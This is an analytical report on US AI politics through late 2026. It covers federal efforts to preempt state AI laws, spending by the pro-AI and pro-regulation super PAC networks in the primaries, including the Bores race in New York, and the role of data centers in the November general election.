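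On December 11, Trump signed an executive order instead. A president can't cancel state laws by executive order, so this one directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and the Commerce Department to list the laws it considered too burdensome. States with laws on that list could lose some of their remaining broadband money. The order also directed White House advisers to draft a bill for Congress that would preempt state AI laws, except those on child safety, data center infrastructure and state governments' own use of AI.

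The order brought back two parts of Cruz's plan without a vote, the threat to broadband money and the exception for children. This fits the accelerationists' belief that they don't have to win over the public first. But lawsuits are slow and a later president can revoke an order, so they still needed Congress for anything lasting. Anton Leicht writes that the White House has also repeatedly pressed state legislatures not to pass AI laws.

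### Polls on preemption

In Nextgov/FCW's *Senate overwhelmingly passes amendment removing state AI moratorium* (2025), one critic says the vote "reflects just how unpopular it is". A vote among senators doesn't measure public opinion, but polling on a plain ban also suggests the public opposes it. While Congress was considering the defense bill, a YouGov poll for the Institute for Family Studies, which opposes preemption, found that voters were against adding it to the bill by about three to one. Some people with no strong view on AI may have objected because attaching it to a defense bill sounded underhand. Still, supporting preemption also hurt Republican candidates in Toscano and Stone's experiment.

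Support for blocking state AI laws should be higher if a national standard replaces them, because voters would then give up less. For example, a moratorium would suspend a Tennessee law on chatbots that talk to children without replacing it, so a parent who wants those rules would lose them. A federal law with the same protections would leave her no worse off and would help parents in states that have no such law.

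In the AI Policy Institute's June survey, a large majority preferred safety standards to no regulation. This offers some indirect support for this view, but the question was not about whether Washington or the states should be in charge. A pollster could test it better by asking a random half of a sample about a ban on state AI laws, and the other half about the same ban combined with a federal law described in the question.

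The description matters because "one national standard" could be strict or light. A voter who prefers it to "50 different state laws" may be imagining a strict one. Leading the Future wants a national rulebook with light regulation, and the same voter might prefer her state's law to that.

### Preemption with federal rules in 2026

According to Leicht, accelerationists switched from calling for a "moratorium" to a "national framework" in early 2026. The bills in Congress changed in the same direction.

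On June 4, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft bill that would preempt state AI laws for three years (Kelley, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*, 2026). The draft covers laws on AI development, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026), so many laws on the use of AI would presumably stay in force. In return, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind would face audits twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

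Even so, the draft met some of the same resistance as the moratorium. House Democrats rejected it within hours, Tech Times reports, and labor unions and consumer advocates also objected. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group thought the draft did too little about "dangers of advanced AI". Obernolte had won a Democratic partner by offering federal rules, but opponents could now argue that those rules were too weak to justify giving up state laws.

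A Senate draft went further in September. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that it would override state AI laws, legally require AI companies to take reasonable steps to avoid harming people (a "duty of care"), and let the federal government block models it considered unsafe. The draft was one of many proposals; Bullis (2026), in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, counts dozens of bills in the two chambers to regulate the industry or help it grow.

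| Proposal | State laws it would have stopped | What came with it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| House budget bill, May 2025 | Nearly all AI laws, for 10 years | No federal rules for AI companies | Passed the House, 215 to 214 |
| Cruz's first Senate text, June 2025 | AI laws in states that took new federal money, for 10 years | A $500 million fund | Removed, 99 to 1 |
| Blackburn and Cruz's compromise, June 2025 | The same, for 5 years, with exceptions | The same fund | Withdrawn before a vote |
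| Obernolte and Trahan's draft, June 2026 | Laws on AI development, for 3 years | Audits of the largest AI developers | Not passed by early December 2026 |
| Senate draft, September 2026 | State AI laws | A duty of care and a power to block unsafe models | Not passed by early December 2026 |

Over 16 months, proposals for preemption had gone from including no concessions to including a federal power to stop a model's release. An accelerationist might still accept that trade, since one strict regulator could be easier to satisfy than dozens of different ones. But a member of Congress who voted for the September draft would be voting for a power that could slow AI development, as well as for a single set of rules.

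The next Congress will probably ask for at least as much. Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027. Smith (2026) writes in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* that this could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight, but won't end the patchwork of state laws.

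## The pro-AI super PAC in the 2026 primaries

Eight weeks after the Senate removed the moratorium on state AI laws, technology investors launched Leading the Future to help elect a friendlier Congress. It spent most of its money on the 2026 primaries, in which each party chooses its candidates. In a safe district, where the same party always wins the general election, the primary effectively decides who goes to Congress. Few people vote in primaries, so a million dollars of advertising can have a large effect.

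Nearly all the candidates it supported won. But most of them were likely to win anyway, and few of the network's advertisements mentioned AI.

### A model from the crypto industry

Fairshake, the crypto super PAC that Leading the Future copied, put about $200 million into the 2024 elections, according to CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026). It supported pro-crypto candidates in both parties and attacked critics such as Katie Porter, a California Democrat running for the Senate. According to a magazine article that Coinlive reposted, the attacks on Porter showed that Silicon Valley's leaders were "capable of political brutality to protect their interests".

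Such attacks are aimed mainly at other politicians. Suppose an industry group spends $10 million to defeat one of the 535 members of Congress. The other 534 learn that they could lose their seats if they criticize the industry and get free advertising if they help it. The advertisements don't have to mention the industry, because politicians know who paid for them. Congress later passed a major bill on stablecoins, a kind of cryptocurrency with a fixed price. CNBC presents the bill as a result of this spending.

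The two networks share a spokesman, Josh Vlasto, who once worked for the Democratic Senate leader Chuck Schumer. Leading the Future's other leader, Zac Moffatt, co-founded a Republican consulting firm, according to Transformer's *The GOP consultancy at the heart of the industry’s AI fight*. Leading the Future funds a super PAC for each party, Think Big for Democrats and American Mission for Republicans. It also has a nonprofit arm, Build American AI, which runs policy advertisements and doesn't have to name its donors.

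Four people gave $75 million of the $75.1 million that the main super PAC disclosed for the whole election cycle, according to Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, a tracker built on federal filings. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and Greg Brockman and his wife, Anna, gave $12.5 million each. NOTUS, a Washington news site, reported that the network said it had raised $125 million by the end of 2025, when the super PAC's own filing showed $50.3 million. The gap may include donations to the nonprofit and pledges that donors hadn't yet paid.

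When it launched, Leading the Future promised to resist legislation that could slow the deployment of AI, according to CryptoSlate's *AI coalition launches $100M SuperPAC to shape US tech policy*. Slashdot's *Pro-AI Group Launches First of Many Attack Ads for US Election* quotes a Washington Post report that the group would oppose candidates it saw as slowing AI down.

### The rival network

Former congressmen Brad Carson, an Oklahoma Democrat, and Chris Stewart, a Utah Republican, announced Public First in November 2025 to oppose Leading the Future. They copied its structure, with Jobs and Democracy PAC for Democrats, Defending Our Values PAC for Republicans, and a nonprofit called Public First Action. The AI company Anthropic gave the nonprofit $20 million in February 2026 and had given $40 million by August, according to *AI super PACs flood money into state elections* (Jenkins, 2026).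 Public First Action said in June that it had raised $80 million in all.

Anthropic donated to Public First Action on the condition that the nonprofit not spend the money on elections. But money given for one purpose can free up other money for another, and Axios found in federal filings that Public First Action sent nearly $10 million to Jobs and Democracy PAC between April and June.

The networks are rivals, but their positions overlap. Both say they want some federal safeguards, and both want to protect children online. Their main dispute is over whether federal law should preempt state AI laws. Leading the Future wants one national rulebook, while Public First defends state laws, though Carson told CNBC that preemption would be natural if Congress passed a comprehensive law. Both networks have helped Byron Donalds, a Republican running for governor of Florida. Leading the Future pledged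 $5 million to support him, and Public First ran advertisements praising his apparent opposition to preemption.

Meta mostly worked separately and in state elections. Jenkins cites a New York Times report that Meta's super PACs were ready to spend $65 million on state candidates who favor AI.

### Twenty-five wins among 28 candidates

All three candidates that Leading the Future backed on March 3, the first day of the primaries, won their races. The super PAC had spent about $750,000 on Chris Gober and $500,000 on Jessica Steinmann in Texas, and another $500,000 on Laurie Buckhout in North Carolina. The candidates were all Republicans in Republican-leaning districts, according to Axios' *OpenAI has good opening night in 2026 primary season*.

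Public First, which favors stricter AI rules, had weaker results that night. It spent $1.6 million supporting Valerie Foushee, an incumbent North Carolina Democrat in Congress, who led by only about 1,000 votes. Her challenger, Nida Allam, wanted a moratorium on data centers and attacked her for accepting help from an AI group. Public First was therefore supporting the candidate who was less hostile to data centers. Three of its other candidates, all in Texas, went to runoffs.

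Two weeks later, Leading the Future supported two former members of Congress in Democratic primaries in Illinois. Melissa Bean won, and Jesse Jackson Jr. lost. According to Common Dreams, Jackson had said he wanted his poor Chicago-area district to be on the ground floor of an AI economic revolution. He is one of the few candidates known to have offered voters something like an AI boom. But he had pleaded guilty in a fraud case in 2013, and Public First's Democratic arm spent about $1 million against him. Bean also had help from crypto and pro-Israel groups. These factors make it hard to infer voters' views on AI from either result.

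Fairshake did worse in Illinois than its imitator. It spent more than $10 million against Juliana Stratton, who still won the Democratic nomination for the Senate (Brown 2026, *AI and Crypto spent nearly $20 million to reshape Illinois’s Democratic primaries*).

By July 9, CNBC had counted 28 candidates supported by Leading the Future. Of these, 25 had won their primaries, two had yet to face voters, and only Jackson had lost. The record is less impressive than it sounds because of who the candidates were.

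| Candidate | Primary | Network's spending | Other advantages | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jessica Steinmann | Texas, Republican | about $500,000 | Trump's endorsement | Won |
| Tom Sell | Texas, Republican runoff | about $579,000 | More than twice any rival's vote in the first round | Won |
| Aaron Flint | Montana, Republican | $877,000 | Trump's endorsement | Won by 30 points |
| Melissa Bean | Illinois, Democratic | $1.1 million | Former member of Congress, help from other groups | Won |
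| Jesse Jackson Jr. | Illinois, Democratic | $1.4 million | Former member of Congress, famous family | Lost |

Sell is the clearest case of the super PAC backing a candidate who was already ahead. The Texas Tribune (2026) reports that Leading the Future stayed out of the first round of his primary and started spending on the runoff after he had won 40% of the vote, more than double anyone else's share. The network also supported sitting members of Congress, who rarely lose primaries, including Val Hoyle in Oregon and Ritchie Torres in New York.

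Suppose each of the 26 candidates whose primaries were over by July had a 95% chance of winning without the network's money. On average, 24.7 of them would have won. If the money had raised each candidate's chance to 98%, the average would have been 25.5. In fact, 25 won, so the record can't show whether the money made a difference. It would be informative only if many of the candidates had started out behind.

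Public First's record is further evidence that the wins don't show voter approval of a policy. By July, it had supported candidates in 11 races, and all but one had won. If a high win rate meant that voters agreed with the group paying for the advertisements, voters would have to favor both lighter and stricter regulation. Both networks could win because they mostly stayed out of each other's races.

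The money may still have mattered in some races. Gober ran for an open seat, and the network paid for nearly half of all the advertising supporting him. Al Olszewski, who lost in Montana, said in News Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026) that "as a grassroots person" he could not compete with that much money. But he also faced a candidate endorsed by Trump, which probably hurt him more in a Republican primary.

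Winning safe seats is a sensible way for the AI industry to gain allies in Congress. Brian Roberts, a political scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, told The Texas Tribune that the AI groups were spending on people who already agreed with them, because "the strategy is to elect kindred spirits". This strategy can work whether or not the district's voters care about AI.

### Alex Bores and New York's 12th district

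The main exception was the Democratic primary in New York's 12th congressional district, which covers the middle of Manhattan. It was the only race in which the networks fought an expensive battle over AI regulation itself. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that the networks had spent $50.7 million on primaries across the country by late October, including $21.3 million (42%) on one candidate.

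That candidate was Alex Bores, a 35-year-old state legislator and former data scientist at Palantir, a data-analysis company. He helped write New York's RAISE Act, which requires the largest AI developers to publish their safety measures and report safety incidents. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, after getting lawmakers to weaken the reporting rules and the penalties. Leading the Future then said it supported the final law but still opposed Bores, largely because he had pushed for the stricter version.

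The super PAC had announced in November 2025 that it would try to stop Alex Bores, a New York state legislator. Bores was running for an open House seat against several better-known people, including Jack Schlossberg, a grandson of President Kennedy, and George Conway, a former Republican famous for attacking Trump. Micah Lasher, another state legislator in the race, was closer to New York City's political establishment.

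The amounts that news organizations reported for this race vary widely, partly because spending rose so quickly.

| Date in 2026 | Against Bores | For Bores |
|---|---|---|
| February 19 | $1.1 million | $450,000 from Public First |
| Early March | $1.95 million | $600,000 |
| Early June | $4.2 million | $5.5 million |
| June 23, primary day | $8.15 million | $19.4 million |

The February figures come from Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026), the March figures from Transformer's *Both sides claim the lead in AI’s high-stakes midterm race*, and the early June figures from Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker*. The last row comes from Nguyen's *Why corporate AI super PACs spent $27 million on a local election*.

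The final totals also differ, from $21.3 million to more than $29 million, because reporters counted different groups. Sledge's $21.3 million covers only the two networks, about $8 million from Leading the Future and $13 million from Public First. Three more super PACs supported Bores. Chris Larsen, a crypto billionaire, spent $3.3 million through You Can Push Back. Dream NYC, whose biggest donors included employees of Anthropic and OpenAI, spent at least $1.7 million. Guardrails Alliance, a new group backed by union members and technology workers, spent $285,000. Adding their spending to that of the two networks gives roughly the $27 million that most reports use. The highest figure, in WYSU's *AI and tech are trying to influence the midterm elections* (2026), covers "AI and tech groups", which seems to be a broader category.

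All the late counts put Leading the Future's spending at about $8 million. Bores' supporters outspent it by more than two to one. Michael Bloomberg, the city's former mayor, also spent more than the super PAC, putting $10 million into helping Bores' opponent, Lasher.

Leading the Future began by arguing about AI, warning in an early advertisement that laws like the RAISE Act would create a "chaotic patchwork of state rules that would crush innovation". By February it was attacking Bores over immigration. Bores used to work for Palantir, a contractor for Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the federal agency that carries out deportations. In the advertisement, a narrator told voters, "It's black and white: Alex Bores' tech company works for ICE." Bores says he left Palantir because of that work, and he sent the super PAC a cease-and-desist letter (City & State, 2026). The advertisement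 suited its audience of Manhattan Democrats, but it was an odd choice for a network partly funded by Joe Lonsdale, who co-founded Palantir.

Another advertisement linked Bores to Sam Bankman-Fried, the crypto executive convicted of fraud, whose super PAC had spent $100,000 supporting Bores in 2022. The narrator asked, "Is that really who should be shaping AI safety for our kids?" By asking this, an accelerationist group implied that someone should be shaping AI safety. It told voters that Bores was the wrong person to regulate AI, but not that AI needs less regulation.

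Public First's early advertisements also avoided the details of AI policy and accused "right-wing billionaires" of trying to buy the seat. Later ones said Bores had seen "how dangerous unregulated AI could be" and had written the RAISE Act in response.

On June 23, Lasher won with 39% of the vote. Bores came second, about 5,000 votes behind, according to The Information, and Schlossberg was a distant third.

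Lasher had also co-sponsored the RAISE Act and, unlike Bores, he supports a data center moratorium. In his victory speech, he told "the two big AI companies", "I won't be taking my cues from either of you". Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser who was about to join OpenAI, wrote that it wouldn't be crazy to argue that Leading the Future should have supported Bores. Since both leading candidates had sponsored the same AI safety law, voters couldn't ask for faster AI development by choosing one over the other.

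### Did the attack frighten politicians or help Bores?

The argument that super PAC spending deters politicians from regulating AI starts with Bores's loss. In *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026), Adam Kovacevich, a former Google executive who runs a technology trade group, says this kind of spending is partly a signal to other politicians. A state legislator considering an AI bill now knows that it could bring $8 million of hostile advertising if she ever runs for Congress. She may not care that analysts think Bores lost for other reasons. When supporters of regulation called the race a victory of sorts, Kovacevich dismissed this as spin from the losing side.

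She also can't count on being rescued as Bores was. Public First Action had raised $80 million by June, enough for about six races at $13 million per candidate. Leading the Future's $75 million would cover about nine at $8 million each. If both sides spent at these rates in every race, some critics of the industry would have nobody defending them.

Others argue that the attack made Bores a serious candidate. Weigel (2025) took this view in *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*, writing within weeks of the announcement that Bores had been nowhere near the lead. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, which favors regulation, said in Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* that Bores was polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved, and that the backlash brought him within a few thousand votes of winning. Liz Smith, a Democratic strategist,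 told Nguyen that Bores "wasn't exactly a well-known quantity" before he became a target.

Bores's rise is weaker evidence of a backlash than it looks. In March, Leading the Future's poll had Bores at 11%, Schlossberg at 23% and Lasher at 6%, while Public First's poll had Bores leading with 20% and Lasher at 19%. If Leading the Future's poll was right, Lasher gained 33 points by June without any AI company attacking him. Candidates in crowded primaries often rise quickly as voters start paying attention. Bores also had $19.4 million of advertising in his favor, and nobody can separate its effect from that of anger at the industry. He probably wouldn't have had most of that money without the attack, so Leading the Future may have helped him indirectly even if voters never heard who opposed him.

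The behavior of politicians and the network afterward is better evidence against deterrence. Lasher evidently thought that defying AI companies on television would do him no harm. In Utah, Doug Fiefia won a state senate primary on the same day after criticizing AI super PACs and refusing to drop an AI transparency bill that the White House opposed. In its election night statement, Leading the Future didn't name Bores and endorsed "strong and smart guardrails". In Politico's *Silicon Valley’s anti-regulation super PACs lose their fear factor*, a person familiar with the network's plans said it was unlikely to attack anyone else in the same way. Citation Needed's totals support this, because the network spent all $8.2 million of its opposition money in the 2026 cycle against Bores.

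This leaves the network with only half of Fairshake's method. It kept rewarding friends, but its threats are less effective if it seems reluctant to carry them out again. Carson called the loss "a tactical defeat" and a "strategic victory" for his side. That is roughly right about the politicians, though he had an interest in describing the loss favorably.

AI was not clearly the main issue for voters in the district. Nguyen cites an informal New Yorker canvass in which residents were as concerned about the cost of living, Israel and resisting Trump as about AI. Nationally, Blue Rose Research found that AI had risen in importance faster than any other issue but still ranked only 29th of 39, according to Rogelberg. Bores never planned to make AI safety the center of his campaign, his team told Nguyen, but the super PACs made it the center.

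### What the advertisements said

Outside New York, the AI industry's advertisements could have come from almost any political group. In February, NBC News' *Ads funded by AI industry are flooding the 2026 election* found that the advertisements for the first primaries, in Texas and North Carolina, didn't mention AI. By August the Tech Oversight Project, a group critical of large technology companies, had collected more than 175 advertisements from AI super PACs on both sides. Its researchers told Jenkins that most didn't discuss AI as an issue. The group can't find every digital advertisement, but its collection covers far more than the few examples that reporters quote.

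Nobody seems to have published a count of how many of Leading the Future's advertisements asked for faster AI development. News reports describe at least eight of its messages about candidates:

| Candidate | What the advertisement said | Connection to AI |
|---|---|---|
| Chris Gober | A "MAGA warrior" who supports technology investment to "defeat China" | Indirect |
| Jessica Steinmann | Will promote "American innovation", support the police and make life affordable | Indirect |
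| Laurie Buckhout | Her biography | None |
| Jesse Jackson Jr. and Melissa Bean | Their records in Congress, including votes for the Affordable Care Act | None |
| Val Hoyle | Stands up to drug companies and fights for local jobs | None |
| Alex Bores (against) | State AI rules would "crush innovation" | Direct |
| Alex Bores (against) | His former employer works for ICE | None |
| Alex Bores (against) | Is he the right person to shape AI safety? | Direct |

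None of these advertisements contains a call for faster AI. The early attack on the RAISE Act comes closest, with its claim that state rules would hold back innovation. The advertisement for Gober uses the China argument that accelerationists make elsewhere, but doesn't mention AI. These advertisements aren't a random sample, and reporters may have picked ones that avoided AI because the contrast made a better story. But the Tech Oversight Project's larger collection suggests that the pattern is real.

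One innocent explanation for leaving AI out of ads is that it isn't a priority for most voters, and advertisers talk about whatever moves votes. Wesleyan Media Project's *Trump Mentioned in 55% of Congressional TV Airings* (2026) shows that they often talked about Trump in 2026. Public First avoided AI in most races too. Its ad for Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, quoted Trump saying that she "will never let you down". Carson told NBC News that his side knows AI "isn't the first thing on every voter's mind". Public First's position is popular in polls, so leaving AI out doesn't prove that a group thinks its position is unpopular.

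New York is a better test, because voters there were hearing a lot about AI. Public First campaigned on its policy, telling voters that Bores had written a law to restrain AI companies. Leading the Future also started with its policy, but then turned to immigration and Bankman-Fried. It apparently thought that its position on AI was not the best way to beat Bores, the country's best-known supporter of AI regulation. However, Manhattan Democrats are an unusually bad audience for deregulation, and the network did say slightly more about its policy to Republicans in Texas, mentioning both "innovation" and China.

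The network says that the public is on its side. In May it released a poll of 1,000 registered voters in which 52% expected AI to have a positive effect and 36% a negative one, according to Axios' *OpenAI-linked PAC doubles down in Kentucky* (2026). Among Republicans, 60% were positive. Republican primaries would have been the obvious place to test whether praising AI wins votes, but none of the Republican ads that reporters described mentioned AI by name. The network's strategists may have concluded from the poll that people mildly like AI but don't vote on it. That would fit the accelerationist belief that organized money can decide policy while voters focus on other issues.

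Leading the Future left public persuasion about AI to its nonprofit, Build American AI, which began a $10 million campaign for a national AI law in November 2025. Newsio's *AI super PAC launches $10 million campaign pushing ‘uniform’ national policy* (2025) says the law would override state laws. The nonprofit's director claimed "broad public demand" for a uniform approach. But Weigel describes even these advertisements, which were about AI rather than candidates, as presenting federal standards as a way to protect children, jobs and intellectual property while letting American companies win. By that description, the advertisements at most implied support for faster AI development.

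The network's leaders seem to expect voters to become easier to persuade. They told Axios that wider use of AI helps counter pessimism about it. Jesse Hunt, a spokesman, told NBC News that the debate was "still in its infancy" and that people would hear more about how AI can improve their lives as they learned about it. This is close to the belief that support for AI will follow its benefits, and it gives the network a reason to elect allies before making the case for AI to voters.

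## The general election of November 2026

In the primaries, Leading the Future mostly backed likely winners and avoided the subject of AI. That was harder in the general election. On November 3, Democrats won both chambers of Congress after a campaign full of advertisements about AI data centers. In the competitive races where AI groups had spent money, most of the candidates they backed lost. But nearly all of those candidates were Republicans, and Republicans did very badly that year.

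### The retreat before the vote

AI super PACs had largely stayed out of the races that either party could win. In late October, Sledge compared federal filings with independent race ratings and found that only 5% of the groups' direct spending had gone to competitive general-election races.

Fear of voters may explain this. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen told Sledge that AI companies had "underestimated how much the public despises the data center buildout". Contested races are also awkward for a network that gives to both parties, because they may decide who controls Congress. Helping one side angers the other side's leaders, while few people mind a donation to a candidate who is bound to win. The network could have afforded to do more, since Leading the Future finished the election with just over $20 million in the bank (Stan 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in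 South Carolina*).

One of Leading the Future's main donors had already pulled back. The super PAC had announced that Greg Brockman and his wife, Anna, would give $50 million, half in 2025 and half in 2026. *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026) reports that in June, Brockman told OpenAI's staff he had no plans to give the second half. He wrote that the super PAC had become "so much of a distraction for people here". Ten days earlier, OpenAI had said in a blog post that no outside political group spoke for it. In July, some of its employees said they would pool more than $200,000 for Guardrails Alliance, which wants stronger AI rules. Brockman seems to have responded more to his colleagues than to voters.

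OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was blunter in October, saying that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Charles (2026) reported the remark in *OpenAI CEO Admits AI Election Spending Flopped Massively* on October 5, four weeks before the general election, so Altman can't have been judging its results.

Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, and Josh Shapiro, the Democratic governor of Pennsylvania, also became more skeptical of data centers as the election approached. *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026) describes a Newsweek discussion in which Andrew Mamo, who advised several Democratic campaigns, pointed out these shifts. Mamo took them as a sign of growing public resistance, but admitted that he hadn't seen either governor's private polling. Abbott lost and Shapiro won, so turning against data centers was not enough to win an election.

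President Trump softened his tone on AI's dangers. In September he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", according to the Associated Press, but in early November Reuters quoted him as saying "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they didn't leave the United States far behind China. He doesn't seem to have changed his position on data centers. The libertarian magazine Reason describes him as perhaps the only national politician who still praised them. On November 19, after his party's defeat, Bloomberg reported that he told foreign leaders "we oppose any form of robust regulation".

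### South Carolina

Among competitive general election races, the AI industry spent the most on the Senate race in South Carolina. According to Stan, two super PACs linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham, the Republican incumbent. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) gives $4.5 million, and other counts are nearer $4.1 million. Some of this money helped Graham win a primary runoff, so not all of it went to the general election.

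Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline". Andrews's advertisements presented Graham as the president's puppet, who cared more about promoting his data center than about lowering the cost of living. Andrews won, in what Newsweek calls one of the most shocking Senate results of the night.

This race is probably the best evidence of an AI backlash. The industry chose it, spent millions on it and lost to Andrews, who had given her opponent a nickname about AI infrastructure. The industry's support for her opponent may even have helped Andrews by making her attack more believable.

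But Andrews's message combined at least three complaints, about data centers, Trump and prices. A voter who switched to her after seeing the advertisement might have feared a data center near home, been upset about a higher electricity bill or been tired of the president. Only the first reason is about building AI, and a voter can fear a nearby data center without having an opinion on how fast AI should be developed.

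Democrats also made large gains in places where AI groups spent little. Trump had carried South Carolina by about 18 points in 2024, so Andrews needed a very large swing. According to The Bench's *RE* (2026), a memo from a group that recruits Democratic candidates, James Talarico did 25.5 points better in the Texas Senate race than the 2024 result, and Adam Hamilton did 21 points better in Kansas. The Bench was promoting its own successes, but AI groups spent only $81,000 in the Kansas race, so a Democrat could evidently win a Republican state in 2026 without running against a rich AI super PAC.

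### Texas, Ohio and Georgia

Democrats won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia after long periods of Republican control. All three states are major sites of data center construction, and the winners' platforms included hard-line positions against the facilities, according to *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026), an Associated Press report published by PBS News.

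Abbott's defeat in Texas is difficult to interpret because he changed his position on data centers late. If he had defended them to the end, his defeat might have been a fairly direct judgment on them. Instead, voters chose between an opponent of data centers and a governor who had become less friendly to them. Some may not have believed him, and others may have voted for other reasons. Talarico won the state's Senate race the same night, but his opponent was Ken Paxton, whom the Texas House had impeached in 2023. That probably lost Republicans some votes on its own.

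The contrast was clearer in Ohio's Senate race. Jon Husted, the Republican incumbent, had supported tax breaks for data centers as lieutenant governor and called them a tremendous economic opportunity. Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that his opponent, the former Democratic senator Sherrod Brown, ran an advertisement calling Husted the "face of data centers". Husted had argued that data centers would benefit Ohioans, so the dispute was at least partly about whether they were worth building, though not about the speed of AI development.

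Brown won, but he had lost his 2024 Senate race by less than four points. An ordinary midterm swing against the president's party would have been enough to reverse that loss.

The list of three governorships is also selective. *The Data Center Revolt Foretold the Election Results* (Garofalo, 2026) reports that Democrats also took the governorships of Iowa and Nevada. They won Senate seats in Kansas, Iowa and Maine. If data centers decided the races in Texas, Ohio and Georgia, Democrats should have gained more there than in otherwise similar states where the issue was less prominent, which a list of wins can't show.

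### Where AI money won and lost

Molly White, who writes the newsletter Citation Needed, tracks spending by crypto and AI groups together in Tech Influence Watch. *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) gives results from the morning after the vote. The side that crypto and AI super PACs backed had lost nine of the twelve competitive races with a known winner. The groups had spent $74.7 million on the losing side of those races and $28.3 million on the winning side. The tracker's *Election results* page counts a race as competitive if independent raters called it a toss-up or thought it only leaned toward one party.

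The combined totals are mostly about crypto. By White's figures for individual races, roughly nine-tenths of the losing money came from crypto groups, and more than $64 million of that went into the Ohio race to defeat Brown. The AI money was much smaller:

| Competitive race | AI groups' spending | Candidate it helped | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Carolina Senate | $4.1 million, Leading the Future | Darline Graham (R) | Lost |
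| Michigan Senate | just over $1 million, Alliance for a Better Future | Mike Rogers (R) | Lost |
| Maine Senate | $810,000, Alliance for a Better Future | Susan Collins (R) | Lost |
| Iowa Senate | $171,000, Alliance for a Better Future | Ashley Hinson (R) | Lost |
| Kansas Senate | $81,000, AI groups | Roger Marshall (R) | Lost |
| Alabama 2nd district | $960,000 in the primary, Public First | Rhett Marques (R) | Lost |
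| North Carolina 1st district | $509,000 in the primary, Leading the Future | Laurie Buckhout (R) | Lost |
| North Carolina 1st district | $612,000 against Buckhout, Guardrails Alliance | Don Davis (D) | Won |
| Colorado 8th district | $600,000 against the incumbent, Public First | Manny Rutinel (D) | Won |
| Nebraska Senate | $263,000 in the primary, Public First | Pete Ricketts (R) | Won |

A candidate's party predicts these results better than the AI group's position on regulation does. Both Democrats won, and seven of the eight Republicans lost. Public First, which wants stricter AI rules, backed a Republican who lost in Alabama even though the district's new boundaries favored Republicans. It succeeded in Colorado by opposing a Republican. The only Republican it backed who won was Ricketts, who beat an independent after Democrats' allies had attacked him for supporting tax breaks for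 Meta.

Public First nevertheless called the election "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", Stan reports. Its own results don't support that claim very well. It had reason to celebrate the result in South Carolina, but Alabama's voters presumably weren't rejecting AI safety when they voted against Marques.

In the Kansas race, Alliance for a Better Future, a conservative group, ran a rare advertisement about AI itself. It promoted the technology and warned that left-wing politicians such as Bernie Sanders would try to regulate it "for their benefit". White jokes that Kansans weren't buying it, but $81,000 is very little for a Senate race, so most voters may never have seen the advertisement. Leading the Future made a larger attempt with Building the Future, a pro-data center super PAC. According to Citation Needed, the super PAC spent $2.5 million and began advertising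 in mid-October. That left only about three weeks before the election to change anyone's mind.

Neither the crypto nor the AI industry has publicly admitted defeat, according to *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026). A spokesman for Fairshake, the crypto network, told an industry newsletter that it had backed the winner in 86 of 93 races. That figure is high partly because Fairshake mostly backed favorites. By White's count, its candidates won all 74 races in which they were favored, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones.

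Leading the Future can defend its own record in a similar way. It spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats, where its candidates won. As in the primaries, such wins give the network allies in Congress but provide almost no evidence of public support. For example, White's tracker lists about $2.8 million in crypto and AI support for Ritchie Torres, a New York Democrat. All but $5,000 of it went to his primary, and he would have won his safe seat in November without the rest.

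The Ohio result is relevant even though the money came from the crypto industry. Anton Leicht argued that such spending works when voters don't care about the industry's issue. Few Ohioans probably had strong feelings about crypto regulation, but Husted lost despite $64 million in spending. Either his position on data centers lost him many votes, or a strong enough national swing can outweigh almost any amount of spending. The second explanation would also account for Graham's defeat.

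### Did voters care about AI?

Campaigns behaved as if voters cared about data centers. By September, more than 700 candidates had run digital advertisements about them, according to *AI Data Centers Emerge as a Hot Topic for Political Ads* (Greenwood, 2026). *Data centers fuel $173 million midterm ad war* (Otterbein and Thompson, 2026) put the spending at $173 million by the end of October.

Groups that opposed the industry published their own totals. Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026) counts 136 races for Congress or governor with Democratic messages about technology companies, and cites an estimate of $60 million in spending. Climate Power, which campaigns for clean energy, reported in a memo that $311 million was spent on advertisements that mention data centers, including $234 million from Democrats and $71 million from Republicans. Those figures come from the advertising tracker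 AdImpact and appear in NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center* (2026). The totals differ widely because they cover different dates and messages. An advertisement that mentions data centers once, in a list of complaints about Trump, might count toward the largest total but not the smallest.

Tech Oversight argues that campaigns test a message carefully before spending money on it, so a message that more than 130 campaigns chose probably works. That is reasonable, though campaigns also copy each other. And according to Reason, operatives from both parties told the New York Post just before the election that attacks on data centers were performing poorly.

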